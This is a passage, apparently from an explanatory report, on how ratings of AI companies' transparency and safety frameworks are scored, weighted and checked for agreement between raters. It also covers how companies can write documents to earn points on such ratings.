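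Comparing scores on only the nine unchanged items would avoid the problem of new items, but each answer would then change a company's score by 11 percentage points. Reading what the companies disclosed is more informative. For example, OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a real loss of information.

Wan and colleagues point out that a company's yes-or-no score doesn't change when its disclosures become less precise. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model on 768 Nvidia A100s and 2,048 Google chips. For its 2025 model, it reported only about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia.

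Anyone updating a checklist should keep a large core of items unchanged. They should also score at least one year's evidence with both the old and new lists, to show how much of a change in scores came from the list itself.

### Ratings that grade quality

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses expert judgement instead of a count to rate companies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts reviewed evidence, organised under 37 indicators in six areas, on nine companies. They gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. Mistral came last with an F, or 0.33.

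Letter grades also have cut-offs. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+. In July 2026 it scored 2.28, a C, so a fall of 0.03 lowered its grade. Google DeepMind's score fell further, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. The 2026 report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Publishing the numerical scores, as the institute does, lets readers see how small these changes are.

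SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades only safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe its seven-level scale, which runs from 0% for a subject the framework never mentions to 100% for exemplary treatment. The levels are closer together near the bottom so that raters can distinguish a bare mention from no mention. SaferAI last updated its online ratings in July 2026. The scores in the paper are older and cover the policy Anthropic had before rewriting it in February.

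These grades show how much companies could improve. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, but a company that matched the top scorer on each criterion would get 51%.

However, Stelling and colleagues concede that their method assesses whether a framework describes the right processes, not whether those processes are good. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model. So a scale with many levels can still measure mainly what is present in a document.

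Graded ratings also need weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a table that uses SaferAI's criteria, shows how several layers of weights combine. Covering the known risks counts for

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5%

of the total, while having outside experts who are qualified to look for unknown risks counts for

0.25 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.33 ≈ 0.5%.

In the transparency index, every item counts for 1%.

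When two companies score close together, the weights can decide which ranks higher. SaferAI gives equal weight to four areas and puts Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. If the area on safeguards counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6% to 21.0%. The AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead, by 2.01 to 1.32, but it also covers research, testing and harmful incidents. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments in some areas, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion.

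No set of weights suits every reader. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), which rates AI products for businesses, defends equal weights for a general overview but advises buyers to choose weights that fit their own work. Publishing the scores for each area lets buyers do this.

### How far raters agree

In the transparency index, the two scorers initially agreed on 89.4% of the answers. In the White House study they agreed on 75.6%. As with the raters in the earlier examples, some of this agreement would happen by chance, and a standard correction is

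(agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two scorers saying "yes" at random, at the average rate in their study, would have agreed about half the time in either study. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.78 for the transparency index and 0.51 for the White House study, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues call their agreement substantial, but it was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

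The White House scorers initially disagreed on about seven of the 30 items for the average company. They settled every case by discussion, but another team might have settled some differently. OpenAI's lead of one item over Anthropic is therefore too small to mean much.

Agreement among reviewers is harder to check in the graded ratings. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C came from reviewers who all gave a C or from a mix of As and Fs. A harsh reviewer who grades every company in an area lowers all their grades but may not change their ranking. Comparisons over time are less reliable because the panel can change, as it did in 2026 when one new member joined.

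At SaferAI, one researcher scored each criterion and others reviewed the score, so there are no independent scores to compare. But SaferAI published a quotation and its reasoning for each of 780 scores, so readers can judge the scores themselves.

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the companies. The researchers couldn't calculate it themselves because they hadn't kept each rater's scores. They also warn of a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a company influences every grade. Very similar grades on unrelated subjects are a sign of this effect.

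### Writing documents to earn the point

A published checklist shows companies how to pass it. In 2025, for the first time, the transparency researchers gave companies an example answer for every item. Nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples, and its score rose from 64 to 95.

IBM disclosed real information, including an estimate that its model cost $10 million to build, so it was not necessarily gaming the rating. When a rating measures disclosure, the raters often want companies to write documents to earn points. But a company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into the rating itself. Companies gained almost 10 points on average after responding to their first scores, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

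Some points require very little disclosure. A company that trains its model in someone else's data centre can get the point for energy use by explaining that it doesn't have the figure and naming the provider that does. It then scores the same on that indicator as a company that publishes the figure.

Ratings of promises are easier to exploit. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, although the company had committed in its framework to share such results. A rater who reads only the framework would give xAI credit for the promise. The researchers accept that public ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. California's law could discourage such promises by fining companies up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, although what counts as a violation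 is still unclear.

Yes-or-no scoring also rewards minimal effort. Firm A in the example would gain nothing by improving all ten items from barely adequate to thorough, while firm B could gain two points with token work on its missing items. On the 0-to-4 scale, firm A could gain 30 points, and firm B's token work would still earn only two. Graded scoring therefore gives firms a reason to keep improving, but it can also reward long, detailed documents that nobody follows.

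Evidence of how companies behave helps correct this. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. But the reviewers found no reports of retaliation at some companies, which could be a false absence if retaliation went unreported.

### "Has a safety framework" as an item

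When only a few companies had a safety framework, a yes-or-no check identified the companies that had begun to plan for severe risks. Now five of the nine companies in the latest AI Safety Index have a framework, but their grades in this area range from B- to D.

| Company | Has a framework? | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C+ |
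| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | C- |
| xAI | Yes | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F |
| Mistral | No | Not rated | F |

xAI's grade is much closer to Z.ai's than to Anthropic's, although xAI has a framework and Z.ai doesn't. Four of the five companies with frameworks also changed grade between the two editions, while their "yes" stayed the same.

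A "no" is still informative, since no company without a framework got more than a D-. The item is also useful for finding companies that have not kept a promise to publish one. Stelling and colleagues list six that made this promise at a 2024 summit in Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai).

Comparing the leading companies requires harder items. Some could come from METR's list of common elements, such as conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight. Companies differ much more on these subjects. Seven of the twelve companies that SaferAI rated scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented a role similar to that of a chief risk officer.

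Even these items may need grades. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model becomes too dangerous, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A yes-or-no item on pausing would have to score a conditional promise the same as a firm one or the same as none. Three grades would separate them: no promise, a promise that depends on competitors, and a promise to pause whatever competitors do.
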